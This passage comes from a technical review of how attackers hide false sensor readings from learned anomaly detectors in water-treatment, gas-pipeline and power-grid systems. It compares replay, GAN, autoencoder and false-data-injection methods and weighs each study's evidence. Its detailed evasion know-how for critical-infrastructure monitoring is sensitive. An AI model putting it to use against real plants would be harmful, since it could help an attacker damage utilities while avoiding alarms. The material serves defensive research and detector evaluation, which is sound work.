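*No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) distinguishes spatial consistency, which is agreement between sensors at one moment, from temporal consistency, which is agreement between each reading and those before it. The paper illustrates spatial consistency with an intruder who replays old security camera footage of a public square, where anyone who can check the weather by other means may notice a mismatch. Replayed sensor readings can likewise conflict with current readings from other sensors. Erba and colleagues found that replaying only some of a plant's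 sensors could raise more alarms than not concealing the attack at all.

In the tank, the discrepancy of 1.3 metres an hour is only 0.36 millimetres a second. Noise in a level sensor could easily hide that, so a detector that compares one reading with the next may miss it. But after ten minutes the reported level is 22 centimetres too high, and a detector that adds up small deviations over time is much more likely to detect the error.

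Stopping the falsification is also a problem for the attacker. After an hour the reported level is 1.3 metres above the true level, so if the sensor's true readings return, the level appears to drop 1.3 metres at once. The attacker therefore has to keep falsifying readings after the attack ends. Freezing the reading doesn't help either, because the flows imply that the level should change by 0.5 metres an hour. Zizzo and colleagues describe the same difficulty in SWaT, where a fixed water level set off an alarm because it did not fit the rest of the system.

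Sensor noise can also make an attack harder to hide. When the detector watched 12 sensors, it caught 24 of the physical attacks, and Zizzo and colleagues hid 23 of them. When it watched 26 sensors and actuators, it caught 29, and they hid 27. All three failures came from noise in sensors the attacker did not control, which he could not have predicted even with full knowledge of the plant.

### Why limits on the size of a change mean little

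The small limits that image researchers set on pixel changes make little sense for the tank, because neither the operator nor the detector has the true level for comparison. If the level sensor has a range of 4 metres and the attacker may change its reading by at most 5% of that, or 0.2 metres, the attack reaches the limit in about nine minutes. The attacker has no reason to stop there, though disagreement with the flow meters could expose him.

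Even a small change can cause harm. If the controller opens a valve whenever the level is below 2 metres, changing a reading from 2.01 to 1.99 opens it.

An attacker who controls a sensor can send any value from it, but cannot change the readings of other sensors at all. Zizzo and colleagues therefore limited the number of sensors that the attacker could falsify, and set no comparable limit on how far each reading could move. Methods from image research often limit the size of each change instead, and let the attacker change every value. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk to power grids by comparing the fast gradient sign method on images and on a detector of false grid data. This method normally changes every number in the input, so the attacker would need access to every measurement.

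### A moving target and a deadline

The third requirement is to reduce the reconstruction error. A reconstruction-based detector returns a value for every sensor, and the attacker has to bring these values and the reported readings close together, but changing a reading also changes the detector's reconstruction of it. To fool an image classifier, an attacker only has to raise one label's score above the others.

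Detectors that predict the next reading add another difficulty, because a false reading also affects later predictions. The detector compares a false level at 10:05 with its earlier prediction, then uses that level to help predict the reading at 10:06. When Zizzo and colleagues altered a whole sequence in the direction that should have reduced the error, the predictions changed along with the readings, and the error sometimes rose. In one case, a step in exactly the opposite direction was better. They needed a search method that tested the size of each step before taking it.

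The time limit is harder to meet in some plants than in others. Erba and colleagues tested an attack that searched for new false values at every time step. In a water-distribution testbed with readings every second, the search took 0.60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so an unusually slow search would have missed the deadline. In a simulated network with readings every 15 minutes, it took 2.28 seconds, which left ample time. They ran these tests on a laptop, and faster hardware would make the limit easier to meet. An attacker can't avoid the problem by preparing one fixed correction, because the correction needed in the toy tank grows by 1.3 metres every hour.

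Because trial readings may set off the alarm, the attacker may also have to practise on a substitute model. Zizzo and colleagues tested whether false readings made for one detector would also fool a second one trained with the same design and data. With 12 sensors, 18 of the 23 attacks hidden from the first detector were also hidden from the second, but with 26 sensors and actuators, only 15 of 27 were. A real attacker would probably know less about the detector than this test assumed.

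### How much physics a detector checks

The amount of water in a tank always changes by the difference between inflow and outflow, but a learned detector checks this relationship only as well as it has learned it. In one of the SWaT attacks, an attempt to drain a tank set off alarms on four sensors. Zizzo and colleagues silenced all four alarms by falsifying the reading of a single level sensor. The detector used that reading to predict the others, so the false level brought its predictions closer to the abnormal but true values.

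Erba and Tippenhauer tested four detectors with readings that no working plant would produce. They replaced each sensor's true values with its long-term average, held constant, or with random numbers around that average. Three of the detectors classified at least some of these readings as normal. One had caught 47% of the abnormal readings before the falsification but caught less than 0.1% when every sensor reported a constant value. It relied largely on rules about what should follow certain events, and constant readings contain no events to trigger those rules.

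The fourth detector compared three sensors with one another and with their own values 100 time steps apart. Constant and random values did not reduce its detection rate, but a full replay of normal readings defeated it. Erba and Tippenhauer then retrained it without the comparison over time. This version missed every attack when the sensors constantly reported their median normal values, though it resisted the other manipulations. When retrained on one sensor, the detector missed every kind of false reading they tried. Both comparisons therefore seem necessary. The evidence is limited because two of the other detectors were reconstructed from published descriptions and this one covered only three sensors in a simulator.

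### Concealment and physical effect

An attack has to be judged on its physical effect as well as its concealment, because an attacker who did nothing to the plant would also avoid detection. These two goals can conflict.

Suppose the attacker can falsify only the level reading, and the detector tolerates a contradiction of up to 0.1 metres an hour. The contradiction equals (outflow − 12) / 10, so the attacker can hide an outflow of at most 13. At that rate the tank still fills by 0.7 metres an hour. Draining it requires an outflow above 20, which produces a contradiction of more than 0.8 metres an hour. If the attacker also controls the outlet meter, this particular limit disappears. Researchers have measured a similar trade-off in power grids.

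Many experiments measure only concealment. Erba and colleagues took the physical disturbances from existing datasets and tested whether false readings could hide them. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes attacks that degraded detectors on two testbeds while evading rule checkers, but it does not establish whether such attacks could make the system break down. A high evasion rate in these experiments is weak evidence of how much damage an attacker could do.

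The conflict is sharpest when the attacker falsifies a reading before it reaches the PLC, because the controller and the detector then receive the same false value. To make a tank overflow, the attacker has to report a level low enough that the controller keeps filling the tank but normal enough that the detector accepts the reading. If the attacker moves the false level closer to what the detector expects, the controller may respond correctly and prevent the overflow.

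### Kravchik and Shabtai's experiment

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, tested an attacker who knew everything about the detector, could falsify several sensors and could prepare the readings in advance. They selected 18 attacks from the SWaT recordings, all of which relied on false sensor readings, and searched for altered versions that would keep the detector's error below its threshold.

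In one attack, a level sensor reported much more water than the tank held, which would cause the plant to drain it too far. When the detector monitored only this sensor, a search found false readings that stayed high without raising an alarm. Kravchik and Shabtai then added one more signal to the detector. The search still found readings that raised no alarm, but the false level had returned to what the detector originally predicted and would no longer have caused the tank to run low. Other attacks were at least as hard to hide, and some failed even against a detector that monitored a single signal.

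When Kravchik and Shabtai also capped the changes at 0.05, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, every attempt failed. The failures without a cap are much better evidence, because a real attacker would have no reason to respect one. Kravchik and Shabtai attribute those failures to the laws of physics, the continuity of the signals and the logic of the controllers, which all restrict the readings that can plausibly occur together.

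Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that their detector was resilient and that operators could trust its decisions, but their experiment doesn't fully support this. They worked only with recordings, so they had to infer the physical effect of the altered readings. As they acknowledge, the real plant might have responded differently, and attacks outside the dataset might have succeeded. Failing to find a successful attack also doesn't prove that none exists, especially given the trouble that Zizzo and colleagues had with moving targets. Kravchik and Shabtai did adjust their step size during the search, so that problem may not explain their result. They also cite earlier work by Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, who brought a monitored reactor to a dangerous pressure with false readings that two learned detectors accepted, which shows that attackers don't always have to give up physical effect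 to stay hidden.

### Was the attacker too weak?

Erba and Tippenhauer object that Kravchik and Shabtai weakened the attacker in order to show that the detector was robust. The attacker knew as much as possible, but was weak because he could not send one value to the controller and another to the detector. An attacker who can do so may disrupt the process by other means and use the false readings only for concealment, which removes most of the conflict between disrupting the process and avoiding detection.

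Kravchik and Shabtai argue that their assumption is more realistic because, in many systems, sensors are spread over a large area while the PLC sits in a guarded building. Someone who tampers with a remote sensor may have no access to the network between the PLC and the detector. This describes some plants reasonably well, but the attackers behind Stuxnet gained more access than this.

The finding is most useful to an operator whose internal network is well protected and whose detector monitors several related signals. It offers little reassurance if an intruder can reach the link to the detector, where Zizzo and colleagues hid nearly all their attacks. That intruder still needs a way to disturb the process, though experiments on concealment usually assume the intruder has one.

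Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai later made the claim more cautiously in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), writing that causing a significant physical effect while evading a detector "might be very hard" for an attacker who controls only some of the sensors. Such an attacker might instead poison the data used to retrain the detector, and they showed that gradual changes to this data could lead the detector to accept an attack it would otherwise have caught.

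## What have tests on water and gas systems shown?

Feng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Learning-based Framework for Conducting Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, tested whether a GAN could produce convincing false readings without a detailed model of the plant. Many researchers had thought such readings unlikely because an attacker seemed to need one. Feng's team trained the GAN on recordings from a laboratory gas pipeline and the SWaT water-treatment plant.

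### A GAN against a gas pipeline and a dosing system

The detector predicted the next readings and raised an alarm based on either single prediction errors or their running total. Feng and colleagues fitted three kinds of predictive model and kept the most accurate, a recurrent neural network, which processes readings in sequence. The attacker knew nothing about this detector and could not query it. He had to intercept the channel between the PLC and each sensor he wanted to falsify, listen to normal operation for a while, and then replace the values. He also had to understand the process well enough to know which readings to change, and by how much, to cause damage, but this took far less knowledge than a full model.

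The GAN was a Wasserstein GAN, whose critic Feng and colleagues call a substitute detector. The critic was trained only to tell real readings from artificial ones. Unlike MalGAN's substitute, it was not trained on the real detector's outputs. The attack therefore depended on the assumption that readings that got past the critic would also get past the detector.

The generator's loss combined concealment and harm:

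L = c + λ × s

Here c is the critic's score, which is higher for more suspicious readings, and s is the shortfall, the amount by which a false reading misses the attacker's goal. If the true pressure is 20 and the attacker wants the sensor to report 16, a false reading of 17 has a shortfall of 1. Feng and colleagues chose a small weight λ, so the generator's readings did less harm whenever avoiding suspicion conflicted with reaching the attacker's goal.

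The pipeline had a pressure meter, a pump and a relief valve, and its pressure normally stayed between 0 and 40 units. The attacker wanted to report the pressure as 4 or 8 units lower than it was, so that the real pressure might rise dangerously. Feng and colleagues trained the GAN on four fifths of the recording and tested it on the rest. The false readings were within 1 unit of the target at more than 80% of time steps and within 2 units at more than 90%, although an error of 2 units is half of the 4-unit deviation. An attacker with access to the control commands as well as the pressure sensor produced steadier readings, but they were only slightly closer to the target.

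The false readings set off fewer alarms than the true ones. When the threshold allowed fewer than two false alarms per thousand checks, the detector almost never detected the attack. Readings that match the predictions better than real data does are suspicious, but neither detection rule flags errors for being too small. The generator did worst when operators changed the controls by hand. The pressure then moved unpredictably, and the generator avoided an alarm by producing readings that did not meet its goal.

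These tests used recorded data, so no controller reacted to the false values. A real controller that received a pressure 8 units too low might have raised the pressure, and the true readings would then have differed from the recording. The explosion that Feng and colleagues mention as a possible result is therefore an inference. They also designed the GAN to learn from readings as they arrive, because they thought an attacker could rarely store them. For the pipeline, however, they ran through the same recording many times, the equivalent of about two months of live listening.

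The SWaT test came closer to measuring harm. The attacker falsified the readings from two chemical sensors in the stage that adds acid and disinfectant to the water, shifting each reading by a tenth of the sensor's range. Feng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it switched on a dosing pump at the wrong time without first triggering the detector's alarm. They made 1,000 attempts, each starting at a random moment.

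| Detection rule and setting | Expected false alarms per day | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Single errors, threshold at the largest error in the training data | None | Almost all |
| Single errors, one false alarm per 100 checks | 864 | About 40% |
| Running total, one false alarm per hour | 24 | About 80% with two sensors, 90% with all the stage's channels |
| Running total, one false alarm every three minutes | 480 | About 20% |

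The detector could stop most of the attacks, but only with far more false alarms than any operator could investigate. The harm in this test also depended on a rule that Feng and colleagues added to their simulation. The real plant's dosing pumps ran whenever the raw-water pump did, but in the simulation a dosing pump also started when its sensor reading came close to one end of the range, so the attacker only had to push the reading that far to start the pump. The test did not measure how much the water quality would have changed.

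### What the water datasets contain

Much of the other work on water systems uses SWaT and two more datasets, WADI (Water Distribution) and BATADAL. WADI comes from a testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. BATADAL comes from a simulation made for a 2016–2017 contest between attack detectors.

| | SWaT | WADI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Scaled-down treatment plant | Small working distribution network | Simulated distribution network |
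| Signals | 51 | 103 | 43 |
| Normal operation | 7 days | 14 days | 365 days |
| Attacks | 36 over 4 days | 15 over 2 days | 14 |
| Includes network traffic | Yes | No | No |

A known fault of SWaT is that several sensors, especially those that measure water chemistry, drifted between the normal recording and the recording with attacks. Zizzo and colleagues show that the conductivity sensor soon left the range it had covered in training, even when the plant was not under attack. A detector that monitors this sensor will raise false alarms. Some researchers avoided this by rescaling the test data with statistics computed from that same data, which would not be available in advance to a detector in use. Zizzo and colleagues instead limited their detector to levels, flows, pumps and valves.

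The dataset's other fault is that it labels the time the plant took to recover from some attacks as normal. Detections during recovery therefore count as false alarms, so experimenters raise the detector's threshold, which makes it easier to evade. Zizzo and colleagues removed these periods before setting their thresholds, so their attacker faced a stricter detector than the raw data would have produced.

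The organisers of BATADAL had already concealed some of the attacks by hand. To measure the effect of their own concealment, Erba and colleagues simulated the attacks again without the manual concealment and took readings every 15 minutes. They describe WADI as small and repetitive. A model can learn such a network from relatively little data, and results from it may not carry over to a larger network.

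### Four sensors out of 82

Erba and colleagues tested a reconstruction-based detector on WADI and BATADAL. They measured recall, the share of time steps under attack that the detector flags. Before the attacker tried to hide the attacks, recall was 0.68 on WADI, where the researchers monitored 82 sensors, and 0.60 on BATADAL, so the detector missed 32% and 40% of these time steps.

Researchers compared three ways to hide an attack from a detector. The simplest was to replay readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day. In the second, a white-box attacker searched for values that would lower the detector's reconstruction error. In the third, a black-box attacker had only normal readings and used them to train an autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input. When the attacker fed abnormal readings into the autoencoder, it returned versions closer to normal operation.

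This autoencoder is not a GAN, although the paper calls it a generator and describes it as "adversarially trained". It has no discriminator, and its input is real readings instead of noise. It was trained only to reduce the error in rebuilding normal data, much as the detector was. Its results are evidence about learned concealment in general, and don't show what a GAN would have achieved.

The table gives recall after concealment. In the rows with four sensors, the attacker happened to control the most useful ones.

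| Sensors the attacker can falsify | Replay | White-box search | Black-box autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI, those on one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL, those on one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The paper's best-known result, the fall from 0.68 to 0.12 on WADI with four sensors, required full knowledge of the detector and a lucky choice of sensors. The autoencoder reached only 0.27 under the same limit, and on BATADAL four sensors were much less effective with every method. The white-box search did equally well on WADI using the sensors of a single PLC, which an attacker is more likely to have access to.

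A recall of 0.12 means that the detector flagged 12% of the readings taken during attacks, so 88% of attacks did not necessarily go unnoticed. Most attacks could have been completely hidden and a few visible throughout, or each could have been visible for about an eighth of its duration. On a plant with readings every second, an hour-long attack with a recall of 0.12 would still produce about 430 seconds of alarms, which an operator would probably notice.

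Erba and colleagues also restricted what the black-box attacker could see. When he could read only the sensors on one PLC, the detector's recall was 0.45 on WADI and 0.39 on BATADAL, so his false readings were somewhat less effective than those of an attacker who saw the whole plant. On BATADAL, training on a quarter of the record, about three months, worked almost as well for him as training on the whole year. On WADI, he did better with a tenth of the record, about a day and a half, than with all of it (recall of 0.24 against 0.31). Erba and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder generalised better from less data. For an attacker with only 16 hours of WADI data, the paper gives a recall of 0.24 in one place and 0.50 in another, so it is uncertain whether 16 hours are enough.

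### When replay works

An attacker who controls every sensor needs no learned model, because replaying recorded readings did at least as well as the other methods on both datasets. If the attacker controls fewer sensors, replay can make the attack easier to detect. When the attacker replayed 25 of the 43 BATADAL signals, the detector's recall rose from 0.60 to 0.94.

Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the features. This fits the BATADAL results for larger groups of sensors, but 95% isn't a fixed limit. On WADI, replaying 70 of the 82 sensors, or 85%, still reduced recall to 0.55. On BATADAL, replaying the sensors of one PLC reduced recall to 0.36, nearly as much as the other methods. Sensors on one PLC often measure neighbouring parts of the process, so their old readings may have stayed consistent with one another.

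Zizzo and colleagues found a similar weakness in replay, which substitutes earlier recorded values for current ones, on the SWaT water-treatment testbed. An attacker using replay had to falsify an average of 10.26 of the detector's 26 signals to hide an attack, compared with 3.74 when the attacker computed false values to fool the detector. Replay also failed to hide six attacks because of sensor noise. When the attacker could falsify sensor readings but not the reported states of pumps and valves, replay hid only two attacks because the old water levels did not match the current state of the pumps.

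Replay is therefore an important baseline. If an experiment lets the attacker control all the readings, success with a GAN proves little unless replay fails under the same conditions. Feng and colleagues did not report that comparison.

### Transfer and a trial on the testbed

The autoencoder's false readings also worked against detectors of other designs. Erba and colleagues trained two more detectors on BATADAL, both of which used recent readings to estimate the current ones. When the attacker controlled all the signals, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for a recurrent network and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional network. When the attacker controlled only four signals, recall fell only to 0.38 and 0.50, respectively. All the detectors learned from the same normal data and used the same measure of error, so this was an easier test than an unfamiliar commercial product would be.

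Erba and colleagues partly explain why these readings transferred. Their white-box search stopped once the error fell below the detector's threshold, so a slightly different detector might have raised an alarm. The autoencoder did not use the threshold. It made the readings resemble normal behaviour, and in one WADI attack it brought the error close to zero. Zizzo and colleagues saw the same pattern on SWaT, where the attacks that failed to transfer had mostly stayed just below the first detector's threshold.

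Erba and colleagues then ran a live trial on WADI. They trained the detector on 15 hours of normal operation, with readings from 62 sensors every 10 seconds. In a seven-hour run without an attack, it gave two false alarms of ten minutes each. They then recreated five attacks from the dataset, which lasted between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the attacks without concealment, but none when they were concealed using either the white-box search or the autoencoder.

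The trial showed that a program could compute suitable values while a real plant was running. The autoencoder needed about five milliseconds per time step. But the attacker controlled every sensor, which made the task much easier. The researchers simulated falsifying the readings, so the trial did not test whether an intruder could have replaced the values on the network. Five short attacks are also too few to estimate an evasion rate.

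### How few sensors suffice

Zizzo and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting an attack as hidden only if the detector raised no alarm on any signal at any time. The detector was also stronger than the one on WADI, with a recall of about 0.83 after they removed the recovery periods.

In both tests, hiding the median attack required falsifying two sensors or signals. The averages were higher, at 2.87 out of 12 sensors and 3.74 out of 26 signals, because some attacks required many more. With the 12-sensor detector, 17 of the 23 hidden attacks needed false readings from only one or two sensors, but one needed ten. With 26 signals, the hardest attack to hide needed 16.

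The difficult cases disturbed large parts of the plant. One recorded attack falsified a flow meter's readings and caused alarms on 22 of the 26 signals. Falsifying a pH sensor's readings caused only one alarm among the 26 signals, and none among the 12 levels and flows. A defender can therefore judge a plant's exposure better by counting the independent measurements that respond to each possible disturbance than by counting all the sensors, most of which may measure something else.

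Being able to predict the plant's behaviour gave the attacker a large advantage but was not always necessary. Zizzo and colleagues hid 23 attacks from the 12-sensor detector, 10 of them with a simpler method that needed a copy of the detector but no forecast of the plant's behaviour. For these 10, they still used recordings of the attacks to decide which sensors to falsify.

### Do the detectors learn any physics?

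Erba and Tippenhauer tested four detectors with constant and random values, and three accepted some of them. A detector that has learned how a plant works should reject such values. All four designs came from leading security conferences, and none used a hand-built physical model. The attacker could prepare the false values in advance, without a model of the plant or the detector.

They also classified nine published detectors by what each was supposed to check. In principle, seven compared sensors with one another, and all nine at least partly checked for change over time. Only two fully used statistical properties, such as a sensor's typical mean, spread and measurement noise. Some of the detectors in the experiment still missed violations of properties that their designs should have covered.

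One cause may be that public datasets contain few examples of crude falsification, so a detector can score well on them without learning to recognise a sensor that reports the same value for hours. Erba and Tippenhauer point out that people could spot their false signals, so an attacker would still have to deceive any operator who looked at them. If such crude signals defeat a detector, a GAN's high evasion rate against that detector is weak evidence that the GAN's readings are realistic.

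### Attacks that need to know the future

Most of these experiments added false readings to a completed recording, so the simulated attacker may be able to do things that no real intruder could. In *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* (2024), Erba, Murillo and colleagues examined whether an intruder could carry out nine published types of attack, including replay, while a plant was running. They found serious obstacles to five of them.

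Three of the five had a timing problem, which Erba, Murillo and colleagues describe as having to know the future or alter the past. Suppose a detector uses the last ten minutes of readings to predict the present one. If an attacker opens a valve at 10:05 and wants the detector to predict the resulting fall in level, he has to start altering readings at 9:55, before he knows exactly what the sensor will show at 10:05. Otherwise he has to change values that the plant has already received and stored, which makes its records inconsistent.

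They criticize Zizzo and colleagues for the first problem, since the attacker in that study knew how the plant would respond to an attack. The criticism is fair, but it applies less to the ten attacks that needed no forecast. Methods that alter a whole window of readings at once, such as the 2021 attacks by Jia and colleagues, are more open to it.

The two other methods required recordings of the plant under attack to train a substitute model. An intruder could collect these only by attacking the plant, which would probably trigger the detector. One of the methods also required the intruder to know exact equations linking the sensors.

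Erba, Murillo and colleagues found no particular obstacle to replay or to three other methods. Those three came from earlier papers by Erba and co-authors, which could have biased the assessment, although the reasons given are easy to check. The white-box methods still require complete knowledge of the detector, which few intruders would have. Neither objection applies to the GAN of Feng and colleagues, because it learned from normal operation and produced each false reading from earlier ones.

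Experiments on recorded datasets also leave out the effects of the communication network. For example, when an intruder falsifies values at one PLC, other PLCs may use them to control their own equipment. To study such effects, Erba, Murillo and colleagues combined a simulated water network with emulated industrial network traffic. They found that replaying network messages could cause communication errors, so that the monitoring system received a different pattern of false values than the attacker intended.

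### Why the results differ

Feng and colleagues hid harmful readings on SWaT, but Kravchik and Shabtai mostly failed to do so on data from the same plant, even though their attacker knew much more about the detector. This is the most puzzling disagreement, because the false values reached the controller as well as the detector in both experiments. The two studies defined harm differently, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

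Kravchik and Shabtai tried to preserve the effects of recorded attacks, such as draining a tank too far. Feng and colleagues needed only to make a pump start at the wrong time, under a control rule they had added. The sensors also matter, because a tank level has to agree with flows and pump states, while the pH reading seems to have had much weaker links to the other signals that Zizzo and colleagues monitored.

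The other differences come largely from the attacker's access and the definition of success:

| Experiment | Do false values reach the controller? | Knowledge of the detector | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, SWaT | Yes | None | A pump starts at the wrong time before any alarm |
| Erba and colleagues, white-box | No | Complete | Fewer time steps with an alarm |
| Erba and colleagues, black-box | No | Only the general method | Fewer time steps with an alarm |
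| Zizzo and colleagues | No | Complete | No alarm during the whole attack |

Zizzo and colleagues sent their false values only to the detector, so they could choose them purely for concealment. This helps to explain how they met the strictest standard in the table. Erba and colleagues also sent false values only to the detector, but their black-box attacker could not check the values against it. Even with the full training record and control of every sensor, the attacker reduced recall on the WADI dataset only to 0.31.

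The detector's threshold can matter as much as the method of attack. In the SWaT test by Feng and colleagues, a stricter threshold reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to about 40% with the same GAN and plant data. An evasion rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the detector's false-alarm rate. Anyone who repeats these tests on their own plant should first set the number of false alarms that operators can tolerate, then measure how many attacks get through.

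## What have tests on power-grid monitoring shown?

Detectors for water and gas systems have to learn from recorded data how one reading depends on another. Grid operators already have equations that describe these relationships, and engineers have used them since the 1970s to catch faulty measurements. An attacker on a grid may therefore face two kinds of check, one based on these equations and one learned from data.

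### State estimation and the residual test

Grid operators need to know the voltage at every bus (a point where lines, generators or customers connect to the grid) and the power flowing along every line. Their meters do not cover everything, and each has some error, so they use state estimation to find the set of voltages, known as the state, that best fits all the measurements. They use the result to decide how much each power station should produce and to work out what would happen if a line or generator failed.

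In its simplest form, the relation between the measurements and the state is:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of measurements, x is the state and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers that relates each measurement to each part of the state. Its values depend on the layout of the network and the electrical properties of its lines. This linear equation, called the DC model, is an approximation. The AC model replaces Hx with nonlinear equations, which are more accurate but take more computation and do not always lead to a solution.

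Because there are more measurements than unknowns, usually no state fits all the measurements exactly. The estimator picks the state x̂ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between z and Hx̂, giving more weight to more accurate meters. The differences, z − Hx̂, are called the residuals. The residual test, also called bad-data detection, raises an alarm if the sum of the squared residuals exceeds a threshold.

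Consider an invented grid with one unknown, x, and three equally accurate meters that should read x, x and 2x. The best estimate is:

x̂ = (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃) / 6

The true value of x is 10, and the alarm threshold is 1.

| Readings | What happened | Estimate | Squared residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 20) | Nothing | 10 | 0 | No |
| (13, 10, 20) | The first meter is faulty | 10.5 | 7.5 | Yes |
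| (11, 11, 22) | An attacker altered all three | 11 | 0 | No |
| (11, 11, 20) | An attacker altered two, and the third is protected | 10.33 | 1.33 | Yes |

The test works well on the faulty meter because that meter's reading doesn't match the other two, but it fails completely when the attacker alters all three readings in proportion.

On a real grid, engineers set the threshold from the false-alarm rate they will accept. If the meter errors follow a normal distribution, the weighted total follows a chi-square distribution, whose average equals the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe this chi-square test as the most widely deployed check of its kind. Engineers also commonly look for the meter with the largest residual relative to its expected error.

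### Errors that fit the grid model

The third row of the table is an example of false data injection, the alteration of measurements so that the state estimate is wrong. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that it works for any grid under the DC model. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by c and adds Hc to the measurements. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

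(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The added error cancels out, so if the original measurements would have passed the test, the altered ones pass too, however large c is. In the toy grid, H is (1, 1, 2) and c is 1, so the attacker adds (1, 1, 2) to the measurements.

Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that existing methods for handling several faulty meters with related errors do not catch an attacker, because every method they examined relied on bad measurements producing large residuals. In simulations on standard test networks with 9 to 300 buses, they also found that the attacker rarely needed to alter many meters, because each part of the state affects only nearby measurements. On the 300-bus network, altering 10 of the 1,122 meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one part of the state.

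The proof assumes that the attacker knows H and can change every reading that the chosen error affects. If the attacker cannot change one of those readings, as in the last row of the table, the cancellation is incomplete. The attacker can still introduce a small error without detection. Raising the first two readings by 0.8 instead of 1 produces an estimate of 10.27 and a squared residual of 0.85, which passes the test. The largest hidden error in the estimate is about 0.29 when the third meter is protected, and unlimited when the attacker controls all three. The longer 2011 version of Liu, Ning and Reiter's paper examines such attacks, which exploit the small errors that the test has to tolerate.

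That version also discusses the practical difficulties for an attacker more openly. H changes often because of daily maintenance and unexpected equipment failures, and normally only the control centre has the current matrix. Many meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators may notice that something is wrong even if the test does not detect it. On large grids the DC model becomes inaccurate, so false data that fit it perfectly may not fit the AC equations that an operator's software uses.

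Xiao and Weng use geometry to explain why the AC equations do not remove the blind spot. In the toy grid, the readings that agree with the model form a straight line through three-dimensional space, (x, x, 2x). The squared residual is the squared distance from that line, so an attacker can move the readings along the line without changing the residual. With AC equations, the line becomes a curved surface in a space with many more dimensions, but the test still measures only the distance to that surface. In both cases, false readings pass the test if they are consistent with the model. How easily an attacker can find such readings without knowing H is a separate question.

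### Why researchers added learned detectors, and then tried GANs

The residual test does not use past data, so it treats an estimate of 11 the same as an estimate of 10, even if x has stayed between 9.5 and 10.5 at this hour all year. A learned detector can use that history. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) states that classical false data injection often pushes the measurements away from their normal pattern, and that learned detectors flag the deviation. Xiao and Weng give two further reasons for the interest in learned detectors: grids have more sensors than before, and operators may be unsure of the network's exact layout or line properties.

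Reconstruction-based detectors share the weakness of the residual test because they also measure how far the readings are from a surface, in this case one learned from data. Xiao and Weng argue that consistent false readings can defeat them for the same reason. Detectors based on changes over time use different evidence but need a sequence of readings.

The 2009 attack required knowing H and risked looking unusual. A GAN trained on archived measurements can address both problems, because it imitates normal data and does not need H. Defenders also use generative models, which can supply the varied attack examples that detectors need for training, as *GenAI-FDIA* (2026) explains.

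Early results were modest. Most of the first GAN attacks used the DC model on networks of 5 to 30 buses. Liu, Wu and Liu cite one experiment in which only about 55% of the generated measurements passed the residual test before the researchers added a separate step to refine them. Xiao and Weng identify one reason learned attacks can fail. An autoencoder that rebuilds every normal reading perfectly can still produce impossible readings when someone changes its internal summary, because its training didn't cover such changes. The test checks each set of readings against equations, so readings that are realistic only on average can fail it.

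### Readings that fit too well

Later generative models produced false measurements that easily passed the residual test, but Liu, Wu and Liu found that the output of some models fit the equations better than real measurements do. They simulated networks of 14 and 118 buses with the AC model and tested three learned attacks: a plain neural network that fills in missing measurements, an autoencoder, and a GAN combined with an autoencoder. The attacker had historical records but no model of the grid, and could replace all the measurements before they reached the control centre.

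On the 14-bus network, the estimator used 68 measurements to find 27 unknowns, so the weighted squared residual should average about 41. The alarm threshold was 56.9, for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The median residual was 40.2 for normal data and 1.9 for the GAN's data. Liu, Wu and Liu therefore tried a two-sided test, which also raises an alarm when the residual is unusually small.

| Network | Attack | Median residual (normal data) | Median residual (attack) | Caught by the residual test | Caught by the two-sided test |
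|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | Neural network | 40.2 | 7.7 | 3% | 93% |
| 14 buses | Autoencoder | 40.2 | 10.0 | 1% | 89% |
| 14 buses | GAN | 40.2 | 1.9 | 5% | 92% |
| 118 buses | Neural network | 354.7 | 16.0 | 4% | 99% |
| 118 buses | Autoencoder | 354.7 | 12.4 | 5% | 99% |
| 118 buses | GAN | 354.7 | 8.0 | 2% | 99% |

The two-sided test gave false alarms on about 4% of normal measurements, no more than the ordinary test.

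The cause is the meters' random error. A generator learns the regular relations between measurements but cannot predict each meter's random error, so it tends to leave the error out. If the meters in the toy grid read (10.1, 9.9, 20.2), the squared residual is 0.03, while a generator's readings of exactly (11, 11, 22) give zero. One perfect fit proves little, but real meters would almost never fit perfectly hour after hour. Feng and colleagues saw a similar effect on their gas pipeline, where false readings set off fewer alarms than true ones.

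The two-sided test works against attacks that replace measurements with cleaned-up versions, but it can miss an attacker who knows H. If the attacker adds (1, 1, 2) to the true readings, the meters send (11.1, 10.9, 22.2), which still contain the meters' random errors, and the residual stays at 0.03. By the 2009 proof, the test cannot tell these readings from the originals. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test an attacker who knows about the two-sided test and adapts to it.

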